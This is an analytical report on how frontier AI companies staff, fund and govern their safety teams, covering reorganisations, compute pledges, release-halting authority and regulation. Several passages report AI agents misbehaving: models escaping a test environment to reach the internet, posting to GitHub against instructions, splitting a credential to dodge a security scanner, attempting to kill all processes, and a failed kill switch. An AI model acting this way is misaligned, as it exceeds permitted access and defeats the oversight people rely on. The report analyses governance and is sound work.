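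The previous head of safety systems, Johannes Heidecke, told staff the same week that he was leaving. He had joined in 2021 as a safety analyst and became head in 2024, after Lilian Weng left to help found another AI company. *OpenAI folds safety into research as head of safety exits* (Stan, 2026) reports that the role covered both the alignment of current models and the preparedness tests. Heidecke's departure followed the reorganisation, but the timing alone doesn't show that the reorganisation caused it.

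Chen justified the merger by saying that OpenAI was training models much faster and releasing them sooner, which made safety work harder to coordinate. He wanted safety staff to have "an earlier and more direct role" in decisions about models and launches. This makes sense, because if only a few weeks separate training from release, a department that first sees a model near the end has little time to find a fault and almost none to fix it.

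The drawback is that Glaese alone now has to weigh research progress against safety. When two executives of equal rank disagree about whether a model is ready, they have to take the disagreement to someone above them. When one executive runs both groups, that person can settle the disagreement, and the chief executive may never hear of it.

Other safety leaders left around the same time. Axios' *OpenAI sheds senior execs in pre-IPO refresh* (2026) listed Agarwal, who left in July, and Chloé Bakalar, the head of ethics. But the company also lost its chief revenue officer, a former chief operating officer and Altman's deputy within about a month, as it prepared to go public. Because the safety departures were part of a wider turnover, they are weaker evidence of trouble over safety than they would be on their own.

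### The dispute over Preparedness

In August 2026 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded its Preparedness team at the end of July, and that senior staff in existing teams had taken over subjects such as biological risk and cybersecurity. The timing looked bad because OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face only weeks before. Brockman defended the changes as a "deeper integration between research, safety and security and model development", according to Calcalist's *OpenAI disbands team tasked with preparing for catastrophic AI risks*.

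OpenAI denied that it had disbanded the team. A spokesperson said the company had "strong research leaders" for cybersecurity, biological and chemical risks, and AI's ability to improve itself, and that all of them reported to Jain. In *OpenAI denies disbanding its preparedness team* (2026), Engadget apologised for its original story and said it understood that the only change was Scandinaro's removal as head. Constantin (2026) kept the original article, *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks*, but put the denial above it and noted that the Financial Times had not withdrawn its report.

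The two sides agree that preparedness work continues, that different senior people lead it for different subjects, and that Scandinaro no longer runs it. OpenAI's statement added that the subject leads report to Jain, which nobody has disputed. Constantin found no sign that anyone had lost their job.

The Financial Times and OpenAI disagree about whether the Preparedness staff still form a team. The newspaper reported that the leads sit inside other teams, while OpenAI says the Preparedness team still exists. Both descriptions could fit a group that has no head of its own and whose members work in several departments. To settle the question, OpenAI would have to show that the group still has its own staff and plans its work together.

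### Does merging put safety into every project?

OpenAI and other companies say that safety work does more good when it is spread throughout the company. Anthropic's blackmail study is some evidence for this, because its researchers needed to see and change what went into training. A separate team at OpenAI would have to ask for that access.

OpenAI's handling of a model called Astra is also encouraging, because it shows that preparedness testing was still producing unwelcome results two months after the merger and that the company acted on at least one of them. In September 2026 OpenAI rated Astra "Critical" for its hacking ability, the first time it had given any model that rating, according to Infobae's *El exjefe de seguridad de OpenAI volvió a la empresa* (2026). With suitable tools and access, Astra could find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and work out how to exploit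 them, without a person guiding each step. OpenAI delayed parts of Astra's development and release while it strengthened the protections.

In November OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* described precautions at every stage of a model's life. Researchers first work with a model in an isolated environment. They test its alignment and monitor its behaviour when staff begin using it, and they add protections against misuse before outsiders get access. If staff follow these procedures, safety work reaches every major model. But a published procedure is weaker evidence than a delayed launch, because the company may be able to follow it without giving anything up until someone finds a problem.

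OpenAI promised deeper integration in May 2024, but Kokotajlo estimated that nearly half of its AGI safety staff had left by August. In April 2025, the company described preparedness as spread across several teams. In July 2026, Chen still wrote that it had "bigger coordination challenges around safety today than ever before". Faster releases partly explain these challenges, but the earlier changes had not solved the coordination problem.

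David Robinson, who led the writing of the safety reports that accompany OpenAI's major launches, resigned in October 2026 and called the company's safety culture broken. Robinson said OpenAI fixes problems after they appear instead of planning for them, according to Tom's Hardware's *Former OpenAI safety employee says company’s safety culture is broken*. The examples included the Hugging Face break-in and a later case in which a "kill switch" failed to stop an agent. Robinson is a former employee critical of the company, and OpenAI says it keeps strengthening its safety practices. Still, writing those reports must have given Robinson a broad view of how the company tested its models, and integration ought to have made that testing less reactive.

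Spreading safety work across teams probably helps with faults that show up in a particular model. It helps less with research that isn't tied to a product launch, such as the problem OpenAI gave its Superalignment team four years to solve.

### Does anyone see the whole picture?

Constantin objected that, under the new arrangement, no single team had a complete view of the risks. Severe risks do not divide neatly by subject. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes models that, during a cybersecurity test, communicated through prohibited channels, exploited weaknesses in shared infrastructure and reached the internet. One team might have seen a model that was good at hacking, another a model that ignored its instructions, and a third a badly isolated test, but someone had to combine these observations to recognise the danger.

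But the agents broke out before the end of July, when by all accounts Preparedness was still a team, so having a dedicated team did not prevent the incident. In 2025, well before the 2026 merger, a former employee told Obsolete that details of safety procedures were "very siloed", and that it was hard to know what OpenAI had promised or who was working on it. A company can therefore have separate safety teams without anyone having an overview of their work.

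Some people at OpenAI have jobs that cover more than one subject. Jain oversees the subject leads, Glaese oversees Jain, and the Safety Advisory Group and a board committee review safety decisions. The worry is that the people who see the whole picture are also responsible for a great deal else. Jain, for example, also has to release the next model safely, whereas a head of Preparedness could spend a week studying how a hacking risk and a loss-of-control risk might combine.

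The company seems to have recognised part of this gap. La Nación's *Prioridad central* (2026) reported that Madry, who had left in May 2026, announced his return on 19 October. Jakub Pachocki, who succeeded Sutskever as chief scientist, had asked for help with the pace and consequences of AI progress and how they should shape OpenAI's strategy. Madry said that AI had entered "a different regime" since he left and that safety had to become a central priority.

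This job suits someone who looks across subjects, and Madry has done similar work before. However, neither he nor Pachocki gave him a formal title or announced a team. Other changes that autumn make it harder to tell whether OpenAI was getting better at hearing bad news. In October it dismissed three safety researchers in a dispute over the handling of sensitive information, and in November it began placing outside assessors inside the company.

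### Telling a merger from a closure

Companies tend to use the same words to announce that they are merging a safety team or closing it, because in both cases the staff join other teams. To tell the two apart, it helps to check whether a named person is now responsible for the work, whether the work kept its budget, and whether the researchers still publish.

A named owner matters because people can ask that person what happened to the work. Chatterji was the named owner for the economists from AGI Readiness, so their move looks like a real merger. The rest of that team went to several places, as did Mission Alignment's seven staff, and Achiam was given a different job. Those two cases look like closures. Schulman owned Superalignment's work for a few months. Jain owns Preparedness but has many other duties.

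The second sign is the hardest to check from outside. Budget here means money, staff and compute, and a team can lose most of all three while keeping its name. Chen's published remarks and OpenAI's August denial included no figures for any of them, so outsiders cannot rule out that the work shrank when it moved. The company could answer much of the criticism by publishing how many full-time equivalents worked on preparedness, and how much compute they had, before and after July.

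Judging by its publications, OpenAI continued a fair amount of alignment research after it closed the Superalignment team and the team's leaders left. It was still producing technical safety papers in 2025 and early 2026, and researchers who left in 2024 are unlikely to have written most of them.

The best publications for tracking Preparedness are its risk ratings and the test results released with each model. Astra's rating shows that this work continued after July. Other items on OpenAI's *Safety* page are weaker evidence of it. In the autumn of 2026 they included new protections for teenagers and a tool for tracking and stopping AI workloads. These may be useful, but a company that had given up research on future systems could release such things just as regularly.

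Preparedness meets the criteria for ownership and, so far, publication, but its budget is unknown. A merger is therefore more likely than a closure. The better test will come in mid-2027, when it will be clear whether the subject leads are still in place and whether the safety reports, which Robinson no longer leads, are still as detailed.

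## Giving the team staff, computing power and money

Other developers are about as secretive as OpenAI about the resources they give their safety teams. Those resources largely determine what a team can find out. It needs researchers, compute for their experiments, and enough money to keep both when the company is focused on other work.

### Why compute matters as much as people

In a typical alignment experiment, researchers change something about a model and then run it many times to see what it does. For the blackmail study, Anthropic's researchers had to retrain and test a copy of Claude Sonnet 4 for each remedy they tried. These experiments use the same specialised chips that a developer needs to train its next model and serve its customers, and the time they take up brings in no revenue and doesn't bring a launch closer.

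Researchers can do some of this work cheaply on small models. But small models may not show the faults that worry people most, such as hiding their aims, so a team without access to large models may have little to study. A company that hires fifty alignment researchers but gives them too few chips could get little more from them than from ten.

Coding agents may worsen the shortage of computing power. OpenAI has cautioned that the supply of compute may increasingly determine how fast its experiments run, according to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Says Its Team Relies on AI Coding Agents*. If an agent writes the code for an experiment in an hour instead of a week, the researcher needs chips to run it sooner.

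### OpenAI's 20 percent pledge

In July 2023 OpenAI promised to dedicate "20% of the compute we've secured to date over the next four years" to the problem it had assigned to its Superalignment team. Jan Leike, one of the team's leaders, wrote that "20% of compute is not a small amount", quoted in AIwire's *OpenAI Launches Alignment Initiative Aimed at Mitigating ‘Superintelligent’ AI* (2023).

Days after OpenAI broke up the Superalignment team, Kahn (2024) reported in *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power* that the team had never received anything close to the promised 20%. About half a dozen people who knew the team's work said it got its compute through the company's ordinary budget, which managers reassess every quarter. Researchers could also ask for "flex" compute, extra chips for projects that came up between budget meetings, but executives routinely refused Superalignment's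 requests. Bob McGrew, the vice president of research, told the team about the refusals, and Mira Murati, then chief technology officer, helped make the decisions. Neither replied to Kahn.

The team, which had about 25 members at the end, published an experiment in December 2023 in which a weaker model controlled a stronger one. But one source told Kahn that the shortage of compute held back more ambitious ideas.

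Most of the sources thought the shortage got worse after November 2023, when Sutskever and other directors dismissed Sam Altman and then had to take him back. Sutskever stopped working with the team, and it lost the only leader with enough influence to argue for its chips. One source disagreed, saying the shortage had existed from the start. If most of the sources are right, a four-year project depended on one executive keeping his influence.

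These people spoke anonymously because they feared losing their jobs or their shares in the company, and OpenAI did not comment. But Leike had already written publicly that the team was sometimes "struggling for compute". So there is good evidence that Superalignment got much less than it asked for, though it is harder to say whether OpenAI broke its promise.

That summer five US senators wrote to Altman. Their first question, in the Office of Senator Brian Schatz's *Letter to OpenAI* (2024), was whether the company planned to honour the pledge. Jason Kwon, the chief strategy officer, replied that OpenAI would keep devoting 20 percent of its computing resources to safety-related research over multiple years, according to BNN Bloomberg's *OpenAI says dedicated to safety in letter to US lawmakers* (2024). Kwon added that the commitment had always covered safety work throughout the company,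 not just one team. The next day Altman wrote that "at least 20%" would go to safety efforts "across the entire company", in a post quoted in NDTV's *OpenAI says dedicated to safety in letter to US lawmakers* (2024).

OpenAI is partly right, because it said in 2023 that it expected many teams to contribute. But it also promised the compute specifically for aligning superintelligence, and described its work on the safety of current models such as ChatGPT as additional. By 2024 it was counting safety work of every kind towards the 20 percent. That promise is much easier to keep, since tests and filters for current products could use up most of the compute.

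### How a fifth becomes a fiftieth

The words "secured to date" tied the pledge to the compute OpenAI had in mid-2023. If that was 100 units a year, a fifth would be 20 units. If the company had 1,000 units a year by the fourth year, a hypothetical tenfold increase, those 20 units would be only 2 percent of the total. As a developer buys more chips, any pledge of this kind becomes a smaller share of its compute, even if the developer keeps the pledge.

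OpenAI also did not specify how it would spread the compute over the four years. One of Kahn's sources described several possible interpretations and said nobody had told the team which one applied. The table shows each one worked out for the same imaginary company.

| Reading of the pledge | Safety compute in year 1 | Share of that year's 100 units | Safety compute in year 4 | Share of that year's 1,000 units |
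|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 percent every year | 20 units | 20% | 20 units | 2% |
| 5 percent every year | 5 units | 5% | 5 units | 0.5% |
| 1 percent for three years, then the rest | 1 unit | 1% | 17 units | 1.7% |

A company can have honest reasons for starting slowly. A new team has to hire people before it can use many chips, and OpenAI planned to build an automated alignment researcher before running it on "vast amounts of compute", so the team would have needed the most computing power late in the project. The four years end in July 2027, and in principle the company could still deliver most of what it promised. But these reasons don't explain why executives turned down requests from a team that was using so little computing power.

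A better pledge would give safety research a share of the company's current compute and recalculate the amount every quarter. Altman's post came closer to this by leaving out "secured to date". Taken literally, his wording would give safety research 200 units in the fourth year of the example instead of 20, although he presented it as the promise OpenAI had already made.

Companies also need to define what counts as safety compute. In August 2026, after the Hugging Face break-in, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) put the compute used for monitoring at roughly 20 percent of the inference compute (the compute used to run trained models) being monitored. Monitoring is worthwhile, but it is part of day-to-day operations. A company that counted it towards a research pledge could meet much of the target without giving its researchers any more computing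 power.

The August changes were more encouraging in one respect. OpenAI had paused many research jobs until it could move them to more secure systems, and it gave priority to moving safety and alignment jobs. When chips are scarce, such priority may help a team more than a nominal share of computing power.

### Counting the people

For its 2026 survey, the Future of Life Institute asked developers roughly how many full-time equivalent technical staff, including researchers and research engineers, worked in each of their safety research teams. It asked them to count each person once, under that person's main team. This definition is sensible because it excludes lawyers and lobbyists and prevents double counting.

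Five companies returned the survey, and only Z.ai gave a headcount, "10+". OpenAI listed eight subteams and projects, including automating alignment and "faithfulness & anti-scheming", but did not say how many people worked on any of them. Anthropic and Meta also named teams without giving headcounts. The institute printed no answer from Google DeepMind to this question, though the company answered many of the others.

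In November, OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reported that the working weeks its researchers documented on safety and alignment rose by 77 percent between January and September, partly through hiring and partly because existing researchers moved to that work. Calculating this requires a fairly good record of who works on what, so OpenAI could probably have said how many people work on safety. The percentage alone doesn't help outsiders much, since it would fit a rise from 20 people to 35 as well as one from 200 to 354.

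After the companies declined to give staff numbers, the Bloomberg columnist Parmy Olson asked Glass.ai, a London business intelligence firm, to estimate how many of their employees work on AI safety, using LinkedIn profiles, company websites and news articles (Olson, 2026, *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don’t*). Glass.ai found 373 at OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and xAI, or about 3 percent of more than 11,000 employees, according to the reprint in Mint, *Do AI companies care about safety as much as they claim to?*.

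The estimate could be too high or too low. Glass.ai counted people who keep AI tools secure or stop chatbots from harming users' mental health, along with bug bounty participants and fellows on temporary contracts. Many of them do no research on future systems. But it probably missed people whose public profiles don't mention safety. Anthropic said the figure of 119 "materially understates" how many of its staff work on reducing risks from advanced AI, and that safety was part of all its key teams. OpenAI and Google DeepMind also called the estimates too low. None of the three companies offered a better number, which makes their objection hard to accept fully.

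A September 2025 count of the whole field used a narrower definition and gave much lower figures for the companies. It found about 600 full-time equivalents working in technical AI safety worldwide, twice as many as in 2022, and another 500 in governance, policy and advocacy. Of the technical staff, 40 were at Anthropic, 30 at Google DeepMind and 15 at OpenAI.

The company figures in that count were educated guesses, based largely on published research, so people who publish little would be easy to miss. Fifteen people at OpenAI would mean about two for each of the eight subteams and projects the company listed the following year, which seems too few. The count also missed academics who work on safety without calling it that, and its list includes Apart Research twice.

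| Developer | Survey answer, 2026 | Glass.ai estimate, March 2026 | Field count, September 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Teams named, no number | 119 | 40 |
| Google DeepMind | No answer printed | Included in the 373 | 30 |
| OpenAI | Teams named, no number | Included in the 373 | 15 |
| Meta | Teams named, no number | Not covered | 5 |
| Z.ai | "10+" | Not covered | Not listed |

Anthropic's safety staff may have grown between September and March, but most of the gap between 40 and 119 probably comes from Glass.ai's broader definition, which included product safety work. The narrower count better matches the purpose of this kind of team, though its numbers are probably too low. Even by the broader count, safety staff made up only a few percent of the workforce. Both counts predate Anthropic's staff transfers of November 2026.

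A small share of staff is not in itself a sign of neglect. According to Mint's reprint, a core team of roughly a dozen people did most of DeepMind's work on protein folding, which earned Demis Hassabis, the company's head, a share of a Nobel Prize. Olson used this as an example of a small project that brought a company a lot of good publicity, but it also shows how much a dozen people can do when the company supports them properly.

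### Why headcount misleads

Researchers at the leading companies now hand much of their work to coding agents, which can cost more than a good salary. OpenAI reported that its median researcher used $2,400 of AI a day in October 2026, which comes to $600,000 a year over 250 working days. Epoch AI's *Economics of superstar AI researchers* puts a postdoctoral researcher's pay at around $50,000 a year, about a twelfth as much.

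The $2,400 figure is for OpenAI's researchers in general, and safety staff may use more or less. It is based on the list prices that outside customers pay. OpenAI presumably spends less to run its own models, but it could have sold that computing time to customers, so the list price is a fair guide to what the company gives up.

Spending on researchers' AI use has risen very fast. The median researcher used just over $600 of AI a day in mid-August, according to OpenAI's earlier report on the subject. TechRadar's *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (2026) gives $1,500 for September. In October, researchers in the top tenth used at least $23,000 a day. A safety team of 20 people would use about $12 million of AI a year at the median rate and at least $115 million at the top-tenth rate, a difference that a headcount would not show.

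OpenAI also asked 101 of its research staff what they would give up to keep their best coding agents for three months. *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026) reported median answers of 40 percent of their team's headcount or, in a separate question, 30 percent of its compute. A typical respondent would be about as willing to work in a team of six with the agents as in a team of ten without them. People may answer differently if they actually have to lose colleagues, but a safety team with second-rate tools is clearly at a large disadvantage.

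Safety teams that use AI agents still need human researchers. In October, agents completed only 46 percent of tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and TechRadar notes that their work can look finished but contain mistakes that people have to correct. OpenAI's safety researchers said that people came up with all the main ideas behind their part of the company's latest models. A company that gives a few researchers a very large AI budget may get many experiments but have too few people with the judgement to choose among them.

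Incidents can also bring large, unexpected costs. Experts estimated that OpenAI spent between $4 million and $15 million on compute to investigate the Hugging Face break-in, according to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026). The higher figure would pay for a year of agents for 25 researchers at October's median rate. If a company pays such a bill from its safety research budget, it may have to stop unrelated experiments.

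### The figures a board should ask for

A board can start with the survey's question by asking for the number of full-time-equivalent technical staff, with separate figures for product safety and for research on future systems. It should also ask how many researchers were diverted from their research to work on launches or investigations that quarter.

The board should see how much compute the safety researchers requested, were allocated and used. It should also see the allocation as a share of the company's total compute for the same quarter, with monitoring and product filters listed separately. The list of refused requests may be the most useful page in the report, provided it shows who refused each request and how the chips were used instead. At OpenAI, such a list would have shown the directors by early 2024 that the company was at risk of missing its 20 percent pledge.

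The board should also compare safety researchers' median spending on AI with that of the people who train the models. A large gap needs an explanation, but the remedy is not always more money. For example, a team that leaves half its compute unused may lack engineers who can set up large experiments, and more chips would not help until the company hires those engineers.

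## Deciding who can stop a release

A safety team with enough people and chips can find a serious fault in a model and still lack the power to stop the company from using or releasing it. That power usually belongs to people several levels higher up who did not run the tests, and the team's findings may not reach them.

This may have happened at OpenAI before the Hugging Face break-in. Metz and Stone report in *OpenAI says it could have reacted sooner to prevent AI hack* that models under test had reached the open internet by 26 May 2026, and that an internal team noticed. Not For Private Gain (2026), a campaign by critics of OpenAI's restructuring, reconstructed what followed. On 27 June staff linked suspicious activity to a cybersecurity evaluation but advised that stopping it "was not required". The agents crashed an internal server on 4 July. OpenAI patched it and resumed the evaluations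 three days later. The company has since written that some early signals "could have triggered an earlier response", but it is not publicly known how far up the company they went.

### From the test to the decision

OpenAI has published the most detailed procedure, its *Preparedness Framework* (2025). Under it, staff test each major model before release and report the results to the Safety Advisory Group, made up of senior people from several departments. The group judges whether the model has reached a "High" or "Critical" level of ability in biology and chemistry, hacking, or AI research, and whether the planned safeguards are good enough. It can ask for more tests or recommend against the launch.

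The chief executive or someone they choose then makes the decision. Leadership can reject the group's advice or decide without waiting for it, because OpenAI wrote into the framework that the group cannot "filibuster". Leadership also appoints the group's chair and members, who serve one-year terms. The Future of Life Institute wants OpenAI to remove leadership's ability to override the group. OpenAI's arrangement makes one person clearly answerable for each launch and allows quick decisions in an emergency. But group members who want another term have a reason to avoid making too many unwelcome recommendations.

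A committee of the board can overrule the chief executive. In September 2024 OpenAI made its Safety and Security Committee independent of management, chaired by Zico Kolter, a professor of machine learning at Carnegie Mellon University. The other members were Adam D'Angelo, who runs the website Quora; Paul Nakasone, a retired general; and Nicole Seligman, formerly Sony's top lawyer. According to OpenAI's *An update on our safety & security practices* (2024), company leaders brief the committee on the safety tests for major releases, and the committee can delay a release until they address its concerns.

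The committee gained firmer powers in October 2025, when OpenAI needed the attorneys general of California and Delaware not to object to its restructuring. Under the California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025), the committee can halt a release even if the model is within OpenAI's risk thresholds. OpenAI also agreed to give the committee "an effective approval right" over the company's actions on safety and security. Kolter sits on the board of the non-profit that controls the company, but not on the company's board.

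Kolter testified in Elon Musk's lawsuit against Sam Altman that the committee had formally requested a delay twice, and that its requests for more data had held up other models. According to the campaign Not For Private Gain, Kolter also said that nobody had pushed back. This is good evidence that the committee does more than receive briefings, although the public does not know which models it delayed or why. The campaign mainly worries that the members are part-time and have no publicly known dedicated staff. They therefore depend on management to tell them what is going wrong, and OpenAI has not disclosed whether they knew in May that its models had reached the internet.

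Anthropic gives the decision to its chief executive and its Responsible Scaling Officer. Under the 2025 versions of its Responsible Scaling Policy, the company's safety framework, the testing teams wrote a report and colleagues commented on it. The two then decided whether the model had crossed a danger threshold and whether Anthropic could deploy it. They had to show their decision and the evidence to the board, and to the trust that elects most of its members, before going ahead. The officer also handled reports that Anthropic had broken the policy, and had to tell the board about serious cases. Anthropic kept the officer's post when it rewrote the policy in February 2026.

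Jared Kaplan, a co-founder of Anthropic, became Responsible Scaling Officer in October 2024 while serving as chief science officer. A co-founder can refuse the chief executive more easily than an ordinary employee. But Kaplan helped direct the research that the officer is supposed to check, and has a founder's financial interest in its success.

It is uncertain who at Google DeepMind decides whether to stop a release. The company's February 2025 framework left the judgement on safeguards to the "appropriate" governance body, giving the AGI Safety Council, the Responsibility and Safety Council, and Google's Trust and Compliance Council as examples. The Future of Life Institute reported in July 2026 that it "remains unclear which internal body can halt deployment independently of executive leadership", and recommended that the company appoint an executive risk officer. The councils may well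 block models in private, but a researcher with an alarming result needs to know in advance which council can act on it.

Under Meta's 2025 framework, reviewers from several disciplines assessed the risk that remained after safeguards. Company leaders then decided whether to approve the model, ask for more tests or require more protection. Meta published a fuller framework in 2026, but the institute's reviewers still wanted a way to audit whether the company follows it. Meta's preparedness staff work in the division that builds the models, so their objections first reach managers who also want to release them.

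| Developer | Who tests | Who advises | Who decides | Who can overrule | What the board sees |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Preparedness staff | Safety Advisory Group | Chief executive or a delegate | Safety and Security Committee | Briefings on major releases, and reports it asks for |
| Anthropic | Frontier red team, alignment staff | Internal and outside reviewers | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer | The board | The decision and the evidence (2025 policy) |
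| Google DeepMind | Safety and alignment staff | One or more councils | Unclear | Unclear | Unclear |
| Meta | Preparedness team | Reviewers from several disciplines | Company leaders | Unclear | Unclear |

### How the promises to pause weakened

Stopping a model is easier if the company has promised in advance to do so. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) compared 12 companies' published frameworks as they stood that December. Nine companies had set conditions for halting deployment, and eight for halting development. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta had set both. By summer 2026, the Future of Life Institute had concluded that all four had weakened or dropped their promises to pause unilaterally if they approached a danger threshold.

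Since April 2025, OpenAI's policy has allowed it to lower its safeguard requirements if another developer releases a model with High or Critical abilities and weaker protection. OpenAI has to confirm the facts rigorously, announce that it is lowering the requirements, judge that doing so does not meaningfully raise the overall risk, and stay more protective than the rival. These conditions do limit OpenAI, but it decides for itself whether it has met them, at a time when a competitor has just overtaken it.

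Meta's 2025 framework had a similar effect because of how it defined danger. Meta promised to stop developing a model that reached its critical threshold if the company could not reduce the risk. But it based its thresholds on how far a model would "uniquely enable" a catastrophe, as quoted by METR. On a natural reading, a model that helps someone build a weapon does not reach the threshold if a rival's model already gives the same help. Each new release by a competitor could therefore reduce the range of models that Meta had promised to stop developing.

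Anthropic made the most noticeable retreat because its original promise was the clearest. In earlier versions of its policy, it committed to pause training or hold back a model if the required safeguards were not ready. In version 3.0, published in February 2026, it promised to delay in much narrower circumstances, chiefly when it leads the field and sees a significant risk of catastrophe. Kaplan argued that nobody would benefit if Anthropic stopped training while its competitors carried on.

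That argument has some force, because if a careful company stops for a year, less careful rivals will have the strongest models. But if every company's promise depends on what the others do, they can all keep their promises without any of them pausing. The institute's reviewers called the changes a "moving goalpost" that had "undermined safety frameworks across the board".

Anthropic and OpenAI have also said they support having the option of a joint pause, and Google DeepMind's chief executive has said he would support a pause. The Future of Life Institute points out that these proposals would take effect only if well-resourced companies in several countries, including the United States and China, stopped together on terms that others could verify. The companies have not specified what would start or end such a pause, or who would judge whether those conditions had been met.

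In August 2026 OpenAI had to apply its 2025 framework, in which it had promised to "halt further development" of a model with Critical abilities until it had specified suitable safeguards. On 7 August it announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out such abilities in its Astra model. It paused some training, and Fortune reported that its largest planned reinforcement learning runs were still on hold on 18 August. OpenAI restarted its largest run on 28 August. Four days later, it confirmed in *Path to Astra* that the model had reached the Critical level.

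Not For Private Gain objects that OpenAI had promised to update the framework before any model got that far, but was improvising the safeguards instead. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) confirms that the rewrite was still under way in August. OpenAI can reply that it specified new safeguards before restarting, though not in the framework. The promise probably helped bring about a costly pause, but OpenAI wrote the conditions for ending it while waiting to resume.

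The episode also weakens the case for dropping such promises. OpenAI stopped some of its most important work for weeks without waiting for its rivals to do the same. Competition is a much better reason to avoid an open-ended halt than to avoid a short one, and a company could promise a short halt whatever its rivals do.

### What the law requires

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, makes some of these voluntary documents mandatory. A large developer must publish a safety framework and follow it. The framework must describe how the company reviews its risk assessments when deciding whether to deploy a model or use it extensively in-house, and the internal governance practices that ensure staff follow the rules. Each violation carries a penalty of up to $1 million. The law lets the company choose who makes these decisions and sets no minimum for a safety team's staff or budget.

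The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, which companies can sign to show that they comply with the AI Act, requires more. Signatories must assign responsibility for overseeing severe risks, managing them, supporting and monitoring that work, and checking that it is effective. Management must also ensure that the people responsible get suitable staff, money, information and compute. This comes closer than SB 53 to a rule against under-resourcing a safety team, although "suitable" is open to interpretation. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed the code, and Meta declined.

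OpenAI published a separate document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, in May 2026 to meet both sets of rules. Its section on responsibility names OpenAI OpCo LLC for California and OpenAI Ireland Limited for Europe. The directors of the Irish company oversee severe risks for EU purposes. OpenAI refers readers to the older Preparedness Framework for details of who decides on a deployment. The head of Preparedness is among those who may propose changes to the new document, but Dylan Scandinaro had stopped leading the team by August.

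Not For Private Gain calls OpenAI's new framework a watered-down version of the old one. OpenAI risks penalties under SB 53 for breaking the new framework, but it does not include the promise to halt development at the Critical level, and it applies mainly to models that OpenAI has released to outsiders.

The criticism is only partly fair. The older framework defines severe harm as the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. The new one sets the threshold at more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage from a single incident, and it adds loss of control and harmful manipulation to the risks OpenAI must consider. It also bars the company from deploying a model whose remaining risk is too high. According to OpenAI (2026), the Preparedness Framework is still the foundation of the company's approach. But the strictest promise, to stop building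 a model, is in that older framework, which is harder to enforce than the new one.

### The White House Accord

On 29 September 2026 President Trump and the leaders of six AI companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a single page of voluntary commitments. Trump described the approach as corporate "self-policing". The companies agreed to four layers of control, which Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord, Executive Orders* (2026) sets out. The table lists the layers and the main questions each leaves open.

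| Layer | What the companies agreed to | What remains open |
|---|---|---|
| Internal controls | Monitor models in training and in use for cyber, biological and chemical dangers, and prevent them from hacking or gaining unintended access | Which result should stop the work |
| Internal team | Check that the controls work and fix any problems | Its size, its budget and whom it reports to |
| External auditor | Have an independent outsider assess the controls | Who chooses the auditor, and what the public learns |
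| Board committee | Have independent directors oversee the team and the auditor, and receive their reports | Whether the committee can halt a release |

The third and fourth layers could be useful because they let bad news reach the board without relying entirely on management. OpenAI's committee already has the power that the fourth layer leaves open. Google DeepMind belongs to Alphabet, so someone would first have to decide which company's board should form the committee.

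The signatories said they would meet regularly to agree on standards, so later meetings may fill some of these gaps. Crowell & Moring notes that such meetings may raise antitrust concerns, and that plaintiffs have already sued over the companies' alleged coordination to slow AI development. The accord says only that it may make sense "over time" to turn the steps into law, and until that happens, a company that ignores the accord risks little more than embarrassment.

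### OpenAI's pause on a long-running model

On 20 July 2026, OpenAI disclosed in *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* that it had suspended its own staff's access to an unreleased model. The model could work alone for very long periods and had recently disproved a well-known conjecture in geometry. OpenAI had restored limited access "several weeks" before it published the account.

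The model was too persistent. In one test, OpenAI told it to post its results only on Slack, the company's internal messaging service, but the public benchmark came with instructions to post results on GitHub, a public site for sharing code. The model spent an hour finding a hole in its isolated test environment and then posted the results on GitHub. In another case, a security scanner blocked it from using an access credential, so it split the credential into two disguised pieces and put them back together later. OpenAI's existing tests had not caught this kind of behaviour.

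After the pause, OpenAI turned the failures into new tests and trained the model to remember its instructions for longer. It also built a monitor that follows a whole session and can suspend it. When staff replayed some of the situations in which the model had misbehaved, the monitor caught considerably more of the bad actions than the earlier safeguards had. OpenAI judged the actions it missed to be low in severity. One of them was a command to shut down every process the model had permission to stop, which failed only because it timed out. Some people would consider that more serious, so it matters that OpenAI made the judgement itself.

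OpenAI does not say who paused access to the model. Its account uses "we" throughout, whether for seeing the problems, pausing access or concluding that the model could return. OpenAI mentions neither the Safety Advisory Group nor the board committee, and names no executive. The Preparedness Framework covers important agents that only staff use if they are a substantial advance in ability, so the Safety Advisory Group should probably have reviewed this model before staff first got access. The pause shows that someone at OpenAI could withdraw a powerful model from colleagues who were using it, but not whether a safety researcher could have done so over a research leader's objection.

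The company was a little more open in September, when it held back GPT-6.1 Astra, which had been planned for release in October. Saachi Jain, the head of safety systems, said publicly that the model "didn't quite meet the bar" for staying within its instructions and authority and for telling users accurately what it had done, according to CBS News' *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns*. Jackson (2026), in *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call*, gave OpenAI credit but argued that a private company should not be the one deciding whether to release a potentially dangerous product.

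### Anthropic's restricted release of Mythos Preview

In April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview and decided not to offer it to the public. The model could find and exploit unknown software flaws without human guidance. According to the Future of Life Institute, it had found thousands of them, in virtually every major operating system and web browser, and some runs cost under $50. Anthropic gave access to a limited group of technology companies and other organisations so that they could find and repair flaws before attackers had similar tools.

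Anthropic said in the safety report released with the model that its Responsible Scaling Policy had not required this restriction. The company's leaders were therefore more careful than their rules demanded, which speaks well of their judgement, but a different chief executive could have released the model to everyone without breaking the policy. Anthropic presented the choice as the company's own and did not say who had proposed it or whether anyone had objected. The policy normally leaves such questions to the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, so they very likely approved the restriction.

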